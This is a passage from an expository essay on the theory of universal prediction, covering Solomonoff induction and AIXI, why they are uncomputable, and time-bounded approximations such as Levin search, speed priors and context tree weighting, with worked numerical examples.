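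Suppose a ticket costs 65 cents and pays a dollar if the coin's next toss is heads. If the learner estimates the probability of heads at 2/3, it should buy the ticket, for an expected profit of 1.7 cents. If it can first watch a real toss for free, it will buy after a head, when the expected profit is 4.2 cents, and decline after a tail, when the ticket is worth only 62 cents. This raises its expected profit before the free toss to 2.8 cents, so the toss is worth a little over a cent. A simulated toss is worth nothing, because the learner should buy the ticket whatever the result. If it mistook the simulated toss for a real one, it would turn down a good bet after a simulated tail, which happens a third of the time, and its expected profit would fall to 1.1 cents.

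Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note that was not published in his lifetime, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the theorem in 1954. Savage and Good both assumed that the agent learns its evidence with certainty and updates by Bayes' rule. Graves (1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*.

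Hutter's agent AIXI simulates the results of every available action before it chooses one, but it uses these simulations only to rank the actions. The relative weights of the programs stay the same until AIXI receives a real observation from the environment.

AIXI can also plan to learn. It can calculate that opening a box would reveal which of two programs is right, and that this would be worth the effort. Imagining the contents would not reveal which program is right, because the beliefs AIXI expects to hold after each possible result average out to the beliefs it has now. With the coin, a real head would raise the estimate to 9/13 and a tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighted by the probabilities of a head (2/3) and a tail (1/3), these average to the current estimate of 2/3.

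### Logical omniscience

Yet people do learn from simulations and from thinking. They can because they don't meet the argument's first condition, that P(W | H) is available before the simulation starts. This condition is a form of logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

Suppose a chess player wants to know whether White can force checkmate within eight moves from some position. The rules and the position determine the answer, so the ideal predictor, given both, would already assign a forced checkmate a probability of 1 or 0. A human player might start at 60 percent, work through the variations and find the checkmate. In the notation of the proof, H determines D, so P(D | H) should have been 1 from the start. The player learned something from the result because they had assigned it 0.6.

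With unlimited computation, a learner can work out what its evidence implies for every question that a program can answer. Simulation then tells it nothing new, provided it also follows Bayes' rule and doesn't mislead itself by counting simulated tosses as real. A learner that always handles evidence correctly but has little time can still gain from a simulation, because it hasn't yet worked out everything that its evidence implies. For this reason, some theories of rational belief drop the assumption of logical omniscience and allow thinking alone to change a probability.

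Ebtekar and colleagues use the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, to show how far the assumption reaches. Researchers developed its code partly through mathematical reasoning and old data, so to that extent someone could in principle have derived it from what people knew in 1960. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that even Plato might have discovered it if he had infinite computation to search for good predictors. They leave open how much of the design is a historical accident.

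In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that the standard measures of information give strange answers about real systems. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and a simple training procedure, yet by the standard measures it learned almost nothing. The theorems are correct, but they assume an observer with unlimited computation. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited time.

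### Experiments, borrowed programs and oracles

The argument applies only to results that the predictor computes from what it already has. It doesn't cover real experiments, because their results depend on W. An agent learns nothing new about the world from its own choice of experiment, since that choice comes from H and internal random bits, but it does learn from the world's response.

Some simulations are experiments. When engineers test a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel, the air follows the laws of fluids, including effects that the engineers' equations leave out. The result is an observation, and even the ideal predictor could learn from it if it was unsure of those laws. Similarly, if a circuit produces "random" bits from electrical noise that varies with the temperature of the room, those bits contain information about the temperature, so they are not independent of the world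 and the second step of the proof fails.

A program from someone else can also bring in new information. For example, a weather model that meteorologists fitted to decades of records may contain a great deal that is new to a predictor without those records. The ideal predictor would have all of this information after reading the code, before running it. The bound on K(f(x)) includes the term K(f) to account for the information in the program.

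An oracle would be a more fundamental exception. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general, such as whether a given program will ever stop. For example, no program can print all the binary digits of the probability that a universal machine fed with coin tosses eventually stops. M predicts these digits barely better than guessing, with a loss of about one bit per digit. With the oracle, a predictor could compute every digit.

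Levin doubted that anything in nature could serve as such an oracle. In his Independence Postulate, he proposed a limit on the information that a physically generated sequence can share with one that can be defined mathematically but not computed. The shared information would be less than the length of a reference to the physical sequence plus the length of the mathematical sequence's definition. For example, the set of all mathematical publications and the full list of true arithmetic statements with fewer than 10^10 symbols both have short descriptions. The publications should therefore contain almost no information about the list beyond what those descriptions supply.

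Even without an oracle, conservation of information can fail for a process that stops printing without notice. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) gives an example. The process starts with a number such as 1,000, which takes only a few bits to write. It runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side and prints the output of each one that stops. Eventually the list is complete and contains every string with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. Given the complete list, one could easily find a string that is not on it, which must have a complexity above 1,000 bits. The list must therefore have a complexity of about 1,000 bits or more, although the process started from a short number and a short program. But an observer could not know when the list was complete, because any program still running might yet stop.

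## Why can no computer carry out Solomonoff induction?

A computer calculating M(x) by running every program and adding up the weights of those that print x could never determine that it had finished, as with the list of outputs just described. This doesn't prove that the calculation is impossible, since another method might reach the same number without waiting. In 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that rules out every such method and applies to any predictor that can learn as much as M.

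### Putnam's diagonal argument

Carnap hoped to define the degree to which any evidence confirms a given prediction. Putnam criticized this project in *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* (1963, reprinted 1979), writing that if it succeeded, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)." He argued that no such definition can match what a reasonably good human judge of evidence might achieve without it.

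Putnam set two conditions for an ideal predictor. In a slightly simplified form that later authors use, they are:

- It learns every computable pattern. If some program prints the sequence, the predictor's probability for the correct next bit eventually rises above one half and stays there.
- It is computable. Given the bits so far, a program can work out the predictor's probability for the next one.

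No predictor meets both conditions. To see why, take any predictor that meets the second and use it to write a sequence of bits. Compute the probability it gives to a 1. If this is above one half, write a 0, and otherwise write a 1. Then show the predictor the new bit and repeat.

The predictor gave every bit in this sequence a probability of one half or less, so it never learns the sequence. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and print the bit it gives the lower probability at each step. (If the predictor's program can only approximate its probabilities, the chosen bit may have a probability slightly above one half, such as 0.51, but this still keeps the predictor from converging.) Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

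For example, a learner with a flat prior over a coin's bias gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits that include k ones. Against this learner, the construction produces 101010... The learner gives the successive bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and never learns that they alternate. If we added the hypothesis "repeat 10" to the learner, the construction would begin with a 0 instead, which would immediately rule out that hypothesis.

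The program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor's program. If the predictor's program is 5,000 bits long, M's total loss on the entire infinite sequence is little more than 5,000 bits, while the predictor's loss is at least a million bits on the first million steps.

M meets the first condition, so it cannot meet the second. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this directly in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If M were computable, one could run the construction against M itself, producing a computable sequence whose probability under M at least halves with every bit. After t bits, that probability would be at most 2^-t. But because the sequence is computable, dominance keeps its probability under M above some fixed positive number. If that number were 2^-1000, the two bounds would contradict each other by the 1,001st bit.

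### Carnap's reply and Putnam's exception

Carnap thought Putnam was asking for too much. One of Putnam's examples was a law under which the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He asked only that a method learn laws of finite span, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it.

This reply has some merit, because the diagonal sequence is designed to defeat one predictor and there is no particular reason to expect it in nature. But accepting it means giving up on a universal method. A computable predictor can easily include the prime-number law, but whichever laws it includes, the diagonal argument produces another that it misses.

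Putnam believed that the argument does not apply to ordinary scientific method. On his account, scientists list hypotheses as people propose them and use the first one on the list that fits all the data so far. A program could follow this rule, and it would eventually settle on a true computable hypothesis if someone proposed one.

*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) builds on an objection by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour (1994). The rule works only as well as the proposals it receives. If a program generates them, the program and the rule together form a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies. If no program could generate them, the rule depends on an uncomputable source of proposals, and a Bayesian could use the same source to choose the hypotheses in a mixture. Putnam's argument therefore limits all methods equally.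 It would also limit human scientists if a program could reproduce their reasoning.

### Approaching M from below

Levin's version of Solomonoff's theory keeps Putnam's first condition and weakens the second. A computer can approximate M(x) in stages. At stage k, it runs the first k programs for k steps each and adds up 2^-length for every minimal program whose output so far begins with x. The total never falls from one stage to the next, and it approaches M(x). Mathematicians call a function lower semicomputable, or just semicomputable, if a program can approach it from below in this way.

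Each total is a lower bound on M(x), but the method supplies no upper bound that converges to the true value. If M were an ordinary probability distribution, the method would supply one, because the probabilities of all strings of a given length would add up to one. Once a computer had found 0.99 of that sum, each of its estimates would be at most 0.01 too low. But some programs stall, so M's probabilities add up to less than one, and no program can determine how much of the missing weight further computation would add. This shortfall, which bothered Solomonoff, is what allows M to be semicomputable without being computable.

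The weaker condition seems to defeat the diagonal argument, and functions on whole numbers show why. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return an answer for every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define a new function g by g(n) = f_n(n) + 1. It is computable and always returns an answer, yet it differs from every function on the list, so the list is incomplete. Now suppose we also allow functions whose programs run forever on some inputs. A program can list all of these functions by listing all programs. The function g is still computable, so it appears somewhere on the list, say as number 50. Its definition then sets g(50) equal to g(50) + 1, but this is not a contradiction because the calculation of g(50) never finishes.

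Levin's wider class of hypotheses also avoids Putnam's argument in the same way, because it includes hypotheses that stall. No program can list just the computable probability distributions. If one could, their mixture would be a computable predictor that learns every computable pattern, which Putnam's argument rules out.

### Why this does not give predictions

To predict the bit that follows a string x, a computer needs the probability that the bit is 0, which is the ratio M(x0)/M(x). It can approximate both M(x0) and M(x) from below, but as the estimates rise, their ratio can move in either direction.

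Suppose the search first finds one 20-bit program that prints x followed by a 0. The estimated probability that the next bit is 0 is then 1. Later, a 15-bit program finally prints x followed by a 1. It has 32 times the weight of the first program, so the estimate drops to 1/33, or about 0.03. Much later, a 12-bit program prints x followed by a 0. It has 256 times the weight of the first, so the estimate rises to 257/289, or about 0.89. Short programs have large weights, but they can run for an extremely long time before they print anything.

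Reversals of this size must eventually stop, because each one more than doubles the weight found so far and the total can't exceed one. But nothing in the calculation shows which reversal is the last. Mathematicians call a quantity like this limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to it, possibly without any bound on the error. Leike and Hutter describe the program as an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the truth if the program has run for long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

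Leike and Hutter proved that no method can approach M's predictions steadily from below. They use a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it, but M's probabilities for the copies do not converge to 1. If M's predictions were semicomputable, a hypothesis that used them for the other bits and predicted each copy with certainty would be semicomputable too. The ratio of its probability for this sequence to M's would grow without limit, contradicting M's dominance.

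Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. Suppose a program could approximate M's probability for a 1 from below. We could run it on the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel until its lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds one half for one of them. This eventually happens because M learns the sequence of all ones. We then add a 0 to that string, extend the result with more and more ones until the bound again exceeds one half, and add another 0. Repeating this produces a computable sequence, which M should learn. But M gives a 1 a probability above one half before each added 0, so its predictions never converge. This is a contradiction, so the program cannot exist.

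The proof only requires confirming that a probability is above one half, which an approximation from below can do. It is also close to Putnam's original argument. His second condition was weaker than full computability, requiring only that one could compute how many more confirming observations would push the probability above one half. Sterkenburg points out that M would meet this condition if its predictions were semicomputable, so Putnam's 1963 argument already covers the attempt to avoid it with semicomputable predictions.

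Accepting limit-computable predictors as legitimate would not give us a best one, because the diagonal argument also applies to them. For any limit-computable predictor, there is a limit-computable sequence that it never learns. For M, one such sequence is the digits of a universal machine's stopping probability, which M can barely predict. Sterkenburg shows that moving to still less computable predictors doesn't help, because the same argument applies at every level.

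### When to stop and predict

Anyone using a limit-computable predictor has to decide when to stop calculating and predict. They might stop after a billion steps, allow more steps for each successive bit, or wait until the estimate has changed by less than 0.001 over the last million steps. A program can follow any of these rules, so the approximation and the rule together are an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction gives a sequence that this predictor never learns.

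With the billion-step rule, the program for this sequence runs the billion-step calculation at each bit and then writes the opposite of the bit it predicts. The program is short, so it has a fairly large weight in M. But it needs more than a billion steps to produce each new bit, so the calculation always ends before the program has printed that bit. A rule that allows more time for later bits might learn this sequence, but like every time-bounded version of Solomonoff induction, it would fail on another sequence that takes even longer to compute.

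Sterkenburg concludes that being able to approximate M does not give us its universal reliability. If a computable procedure decides when to stop approximating, the resulting predictor is not universal, and if no computable procedure can decide this, no computer can run the predictor.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Logicians rank uncomputable problems by difficulty in the arithmetical hierarchy. One way to describe its levels is by the oracle a computer would need to solve the problems in them. A halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program will stop, would let a computer solve exactly the limit-computable problems. A stronger oracle would determine whether programs that use the halting oracle will stop, and so on. Leike and Hutter located M and its variants in this hierarchy, and in *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) they did the same for agents. They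 argue that an ideal should be at least limit-computable, since an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything higher.

| Quantity or choice | What a computer without an oracle can do |
|---|---|
| M's probability for a whole string | Approach it from below |
| M's probability for the next bit | Give estimates that eventually converge |
| Solomonoff's corrected version of M, for strings and next bits | Give estimates that eventually converge |
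| M without the programs that stop printing, for strings and next bits | Not even this, for some universal machines |
| A nearly optimal action, for an agent that knows its environment's probabilities | Compute it |
| A nearly optimal action for AIXI | Give choices that eventually settle, with a suitable definition of value |
| The optimal action for AIXI, with an infinite horizon and Hutter's original definition of value | Not even this, for some universal machines |

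Removing the programs that stop printing would keep M from losing probability, but it makes the calculation harder. Before including a program in the sum, a computer would have to establish that, for every n, the program eventually prints its nth bit. Even a halting oracle cannot settle this in general, because it can confirm any single bit but there are infinitely many to check.

AIXI has two further difficulties when its horizon is infinite. One is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. Either would be a good choice, but which one has the higher estimated value can keep changing forever, so the choice never settles. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. It can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by a clear margin, which eventually stops happening.

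The other difficulty comes from Hutter's original definition of expected reward, which counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing observations. To apply it, AIXI would have to identify the programs that print forever. Leike and Hutter's definition instead counts each reward at the step when it arrives. With this definition and the small margin, AIXI is limit-computable even with an infinite horizon.

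AIXI is still not computable, because it has to learn its environment's true probabilities from its observations, using a mixture that no computer can calculate. If an agent already has a program for those probabilities, a computer can find an action within any chosen margin of the best, given enough time.

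## How can induction be approximated under limits of time and memory?

Every computable version of Solomonoff induction fails on some computable sequences, so its designer must choose which sequences it will fail to predict. One strategy is to keep all programs as hypotheses but give less weight to those that take longer to run. The other is to restrict the hypotheses to a class regular enough for a computer to average over exactly.

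### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Levin published a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as factoring a large number. It runs all programs side by side and gives short programs a larger share of the time. In phase i, it runs each program of n bits, for every n up to i, for 2^(i−n) steps and checks the outputs. If none is a solution, phase i + 1 starts again with twice as many steps for each program.

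Suppose a 20-bit program prints the solution after 1,000 steps. The search gives a program of that length about one step in every million, so it takes about 2^20 × 1,000 steps, or a billion, to find the solution. If the program has 30 bits, its share is 1,024 times smaller and the search takes about a trillion steps. At a billion steps per second, the first search takes about one second and the second about 18 minutes. Finding a 60-bit program that also runs for 1,000 steps would take about 36,000 years.

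These figures leave out some overhead. Since 1,000 is just under 2^10, the 20-bit program finishes in phase 30. If no program is the beginning of another, the first 30 phases take at most about two billion steps. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) count the steps for a version that runs every string of bits as a program. Their formula gives a total of about 62 billion.

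Levin later recalled that the idea came from the work of Kolmogorov, who had used a universal machine to define a measure of complexity that is optimal up to a constant. Levin noticed that a similar construction gives a search method that is optimal up to a constant factor. The search takes about 2^length times as long as any program that solves the same type of problem, where length is the program's length in bits, and this factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But for a 1,000-bit program the factor is 2^1000, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

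In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) asked whether the slowdown could grow polynomially with the program's length instead of exponentially. Every solvable puzzle has a program that just prints the solution and is only slightly longer than it. A search with a polynomial slowdown would soon reach that program, so every puzzle whose solution is short and quick to check would also be quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe this is false, which is a reason to doubt that a polynomial slowdown is possible.

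Levin's search in effect ranks programs by their length plus the logarithm of their running time. The Levin complexity of a string x is the lowest such cost:

Kt(x) = the minimum of length(p) + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program. The 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a cost of about 30.

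Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program prints x in phase i exactly when its cost is at most i, so the first phase in which x appears gives Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number. x must appear in some phase, because one of the programs contains x in full. K can't be computed this way, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x. Kt counts running time, so a program that has already run for too long can no longer have the lowest cost.

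### Speed priors

The same charge for time can turn the universal prior into a computable one. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first such speed prior in 2002, and Filan and colleagues later studied it together with a variant of their own. They call the two priors S_Fast and S_Kt. M gives a program the weight 2^-length. S_Kt divides this weight by the program's running time:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x.

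Schmidhuber's S_Fast uses Levin's phases. To sample from it, one picks phase i with probability 2^-i, tosses coins to generate a program, and records what the program prints in that phase. Length lowers a program's weight twice, because a longer program is less likely to come up in the coin tosses and needs a later phase, which is less likely to be picked. Up to a constant factor, the weight is 2^(−2·length) / t, where t is the program's running time.

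For example, a 20-bit program might take about a million steps (2^20) to print a string that a 30-bit program prints in about a thousand (2^10). Under M, the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Under S_Kt, the two have equal weight. Under S_Fast, the shorter program again has 1,024 times the weight, because the doubled penalty for length outweighs the penalty for time.

For sources that a fast program can compute, the penalty for running time adds little to the loss. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. Its weight in S_Kt is 2^-1000/n², so the total log loss of S_Kt is at most 1,000 + 2 log₂ n bits. This bound is about 1,040 bits after a million bits of data and 1,060 after a billion, compared with 1,000 for M. The same figures limit the number of wrong guesses, as with M. For S_Fast the figures are about 2,040 and 2,060.

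Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for S_Kt on noisy sources, provided that a program can compute the source's probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. If L is the expected number of errors of a predictor that knows the source, S_Kt makes at most

2D + 2√(L · D)

more errors on average, where D grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, an informed predictor that always guesses heads makes about 100,000 errors in a million tosses. If D has reached 40 by then, S_Kt makes at most about 4,080 more.

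The proof by Filan and colleagues does not extend to S_Fast. A program that prints n fair coin tosses needs about n bits, and S_Fast penalizes each bit twice, so the bound on S_Fast's extra loss grows in proportion to n. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast actually performs worse on noisy sources, but they leave the question open.

Neither prior gives a useful loss bound for slow sources. If a program needs 2^n steps to print n bits, the logarithm of its running time is n, and the bound becomes 1,000 + n bits, which is more than the n bits lost by guessing with coin tosses.

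A speed prior also takes a long time to compute. Computing it for a string x means running Levin's phases and adding up the weights of the programs that print x. After k phases, the missing weight is at most 2^-k for S_Fast but at most 2/(k + 1) for S_Kt, because S_Kt gives long programs more weight. Bringing the missing weight below one billionth takes 30 phases for S_Fast and about two billion for S_Kt, and each phase takes at least twice as long as the one before. The time needed for a string of n bits is at most exponential in n for S_Fast and at most doubly exponential for S_Kt.

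No method can reduce these times to a polynomial for every string. If a polynomial-time program could approximate either prior closely, Putnam's construction would give a polynomial-time sequence that the prior fails to predict, contradicting the prior's ability to learn such sequences. Filan and colleagues point out that M and the speed priors can each predict every sequence in some class, and so each must lie outside the class it predicts.

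Vladimir Vovk had shown in 1989 that a predictor can run in polynomial time if it is given two limits beforehand, a time limit, such as n² steps, and a limit on how much of a hypothesis's program it may read. It predicts sources within those limits but may fail on one that needs n³ steps. S_Kt needs no such limits but takes far longer to run.

AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, also sets limits in advance. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes how, in each cycle, it runs every program shorter than l bits for less than t steps and follows the output with the highest provable reward. With l at 30 and t at 1,000, this could take about a trillion steps per action. AIXItl excludes every policy that exceeds either limit, and it may pass over a good one if it cannot prove how good it is.

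### Context tree weighting

The second strategy avoids searching through programs. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, uses hypotheses that predict the next bit from the last few bits alone. Each hypothesis is a tree that checks the last bit and, depending on its value, may check the bit before it, and so on for up to D bits. The bits checked form the context, and each complete path ends in a fixed probability that the next bit is 1.

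The learner knows neither the right tree nor the right probabilities. It estimates each probability by counting. If 0 has followed a context a times and 1 has followed it b times, the estimated probability of 1 the next time the context occurs is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). Multiplying these estimates together as the data arrive gives the context's own probability, which is the probability assigned to all the bits that followed it.

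To average over trees, the algorithm starts with the longest contexts and works back to the empty one, which covers all the data. At depth D, a context's weighted probability is just its own probability. For any shorter context c,

weighted(c) = ½ · own(c) + ½ · weighted(0c) · weighted(1c),

where 0c and 1c are the two contexts that look one bit further back. The first half is for trees that stop at c, and the second half is for trees that continue.

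In an example with D = 1, the first bit is a 0, which only provides context, and the next eight bits are 10101010.

| Context | Zeros that followed | Ones that followed | Own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last bit was 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.2734 |
| Last bit was 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2734 |
| Empty (any last bit) | 4 | 4 | 0.00107 |

There are only two trees. The one that ignores the last bit gives the data a probability of 0.00107, and the one that uses it gives 0.2734 × 0.2734, or 0.0748. Both had a prior weight of one half, so the second tree now has 70 times the weight of the first. The last bit was a 0, so the second tree gives a probability of 4.5/5, or 0.9, that the next bit is a 1, while the first gives 0.5. The mixture's prediction is (70 × 0.9 + 0.5)/71, or about 0.894.

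With D = 2, the same formula averages five trees. One has no splits and a prior weight of one half. The other four, each with a weight of one eighth, split on the last bit, and then split on the bit before it always, never, only when the last bit is 0, or only when it is 1. The formula doesn't need to list the trees, because multiplying out its brackets gives exactly these five terms. There are 26 trees at depth 3, 677 at depth 4 and 458,330 at depth 5. At depth 96, the number of trees has more than 10^28 digits.

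Each new bit changes the counts only for the contexts that match the most recent data, one at each depth from 0 to D. The computer therefore updates D + 1 contexts per bit, or 97 when D is 96, and still computes the exact average over all the trees.

Dominance holds for this mixture, as it does for M. The bound on extra loss includes one bit for each question the tree asks and one for each place where it stops before depth D. Learning the probability at the end of each path adds about ½ log₂ m + 1 bits, where m is the number of times the path has come up. If a noisy source depends only on the last bit and both contexts are equally common, the total extra loss after a million bits is at most about 24 bits.

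Context tree weighting cannot learn patterns that a tree of limited depth cannot describe, and it learns slowly if the tree is large. For example, it would lose about one bit on each binary digit of π. Or suppose the next bit has a 90% chance of being 1 if the last 30 bits contain an odd number of ones, and a 90% chance of being 0 if they contain an even number. A short program can state this rule, but a tree needs a separate path for each of the billion possible contexts. The method would need billions of bits of data to learn the rule, because what it learns about one path does not carry over to the others.

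### An agent that learns to play

Veness and colleagues used context trees to build a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the sum over programs with a mixture of context trees that also take the agent's actions into account. It replaces AIXI's sum over all possible futures with a random sample, drawing more samples for actions that have looked promising so far.

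The agent had to learn eight small problems from its observations and rewards, without being told the rules. In tic-tac-toe, for example, it was penalized for illegal moves. It came close to the best possible performance on all eight problems, including tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a slight bias, and a poker game with three cards. It needed about 2,500 cycles of experience for a small maze, 500,000 for tic-tac-toe and five million for poker. Choosing one action took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds.

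The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent could not see the whole maze. Each turn it received 16 bits describing nearby walls, food it could see or smell, and any ghosts in its line of sight. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, even though the pill makes chasing them worthwhile. It also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

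The agent's settings explain some of this. It planned only four turns ahead, and for each decision during training it sampled 500 of the roughly 5 × 10^21 possible sequences of actions and observations over those turns. Its context was 96 bits long, and each turn used 26 bits for the action, observation and reward, so its predictions could depend on fewer than four past turns, which is too few for a map of the maze.

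Veness and colleagues thought the agent could not realistically handle real images or sound, which would need very large trees and too much experience. They also had to make the agent explore by choosing random actions. AIXI can work out when exploring is worthwhile, but this requires planning much further ahead than the agent could manage. Later researchers have got richer classes of hypotheses by training neural networks.

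### What cryptography rules out

If current beliefs about cryptography are correct, no fast predictor can do well on all the sources that fast programs generate.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, no fast program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes may be an example, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

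Given a one-way function, one can construct a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the generator's program has 1,000 bits and stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. M loses at most about 1,256 bits on this output, because a program of about that length prints it. A fast predictor without the seed loses about a million bits, because predicting noticeably better than chance would give a fast test that tells the output from coin flips, and no such test exists. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that one-way functions rule out an efficient universal learner even if it may use polynomially many observations and make a constant fraction of errors.

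This limit is more serious in practice than Putnam's, because a single pseudorandom generator with a random seed defeats all fast predictors. Such sources are also common, since good encryption makes messages look random to anyone without the key.

The limit is consistent with another result of Filan and colleagues, that S_Fast takes only polynomial time on any sequence that a polynomial-time program prints. This is because that time includes a factor of 2^(2·length), which is about 2^2512 for the generator and its seed.

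*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) formally states Russell Impagliazzo and Levin's 1990 theorem that universal extrapolation is possible, for infinitely many lengths of data, if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Universal extrapolation is the ability, for any fast program that turns random bits into data, to look at the data and quickly produce random bits that could have led to it, with almost the same probabilities as the bits that really did.

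Universal extrapolation would give a fast form of Solomonoff induction. The data-producing program uses its random bits to choose another program, which it runs for a limited time. Given the observations so far, the extrapolator returns a program that prints them, and running that program a little further gives a possible next bit. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the next bit's probabilities, and this estimate favors short programs as the coin-tossing definition of M does.

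*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) uses this idea to construct algorithms for a range of learning tasks. Pessiland is one of five worlds described by Impagliazzo that might be ours. In it, some problems with easily checked solutions are hard even in typical cases, but there are no one-way functions. Computer scientists usually consider it the worst of the five because it has neither fast algorithms nor secure codes, but Hirahara and Nanashima call it "a wonderland for machine learning".

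*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) connects the same question to the search for short programs. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given number of steps. One-way functions exist if and only if every fast method of computing this quantity fails on at least a small fraction of random strings. Therefore, if any one of fast universal prediction, fast measurement of time-bounded complexity, or breaking all one-way functions is possible, so are the other two.

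The algorithms for Pessiland work for typical sources, but a stronger assumption gives a result for every source. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) describes an algorithm that predicts the output of any unknown program with access to random bits, in time polynomial in the program's running time. The algorithm splits the observations into two parts and uses one as advice for extending the other. Hirahara and Nanashima assume that time-bounded complexity is easy to compute in a certain sense. This assumption would follow if typical cases of all problems with easily checked solutions were easy, but it is false if encryption is secure.

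### Experience as a saving of time

Experience can help a learner with limited time solve a problem sooner, even if the learner could eventually solve it without that experience. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) develops this idea for tasks where a program can check an answer, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes a set of tests. Without having learned anything, Levin's search can solve any such task that has a solution, so past data can't improve a solver's eventual accuracy, but it can reduce the time the solver needs.

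If a solver tries programs at random and picks the right one with probability m, the search takes about 1/m times that program's running time. Without experience, a 30-bit program has a probability of 2^-30. If the solver has learned a subroutine from earlier tasks that shortens the program by 10 bits, the probability rises to 2^-20. If the program runs for 1,000 steps, the search then falls from about a trillion steps to about a billion. Solomonoff proposed this use of experience in the 1980s. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which Schmidhuber published in 2004, reuses code from earlier tasks in a similar way, and it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

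Achille and Soatto state the general result in terms of algorithmic mutual information. If h is the solution and D the past data, then for the best possible use of the data,

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D).

Every bit that the data and the solution share can therefore halve the time.

They also find that the logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q), where q is the process that generates both the data and the new task. They conclude that experience helps most when this process is complex, and contrast this with the usual view that simplicity makes learning easier. The two views are compatible. A process with a short description takes little data to learn, but a solver without data would also find that description fairly quickly, so experience saves less time.

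Their results also cover solvers that work partly by chance, such as language models that write out a chain of reasoning. If a successful chain has 1,000 steps and the model produces it with a probability of one in a million, its length divided by its probability is a billion steps, about the same as for the 20-bit program in Levin's search. A search that always extends the partial chain with the lowest ratio of length to probability finds the solution after visiting at most about twice that many steps. Letting every attempt run to its end can take far longer, because a few attempts may go on almost forever.

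With enough computation, a solver could pass every test by brute force without learning anything that carries over to other tasks. Achille and Soatto therefore argue that tests of intelligence should measure success per unit of time or computation rather than accuracy alone.

The theory assumes that the solver can check its answers. A weather forecaster can't check a forecast for tomorrow by thinking longer today, and needs past data to know which forecasts are probable. Achille and Soatto accept that most real problems combine this kind of uncertainty with a search for solutions, and their theory does not cover the combination.

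## Can a neural network be trained to imitate the ideal predictor?

Context tree weighting can compute an exact average over its hypotheses because they are so simple. For most priors, the same average takes too long to compute, and a learner would have to repeat the calculation for every new set of data. One alternative is to do the slow computation once, by training a neural network on examples drawn from the prior. The network can then approximate the mixture's prediction in one quick calculation. Researchers call this amortized inference because it spreads the computation used in training over all later predictions.

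### Training on samples from a prior

The training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, with a probability equal to its prior weight.
2. Use the hypothesis to generate a sequence.
3. Have the network predict the sequence one symbol at a time, score it by log loss, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) slightly to reduce the loss.

The network never learns which hypothesis produced a sequence. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to a new sequence only through the symbols it has read so far.

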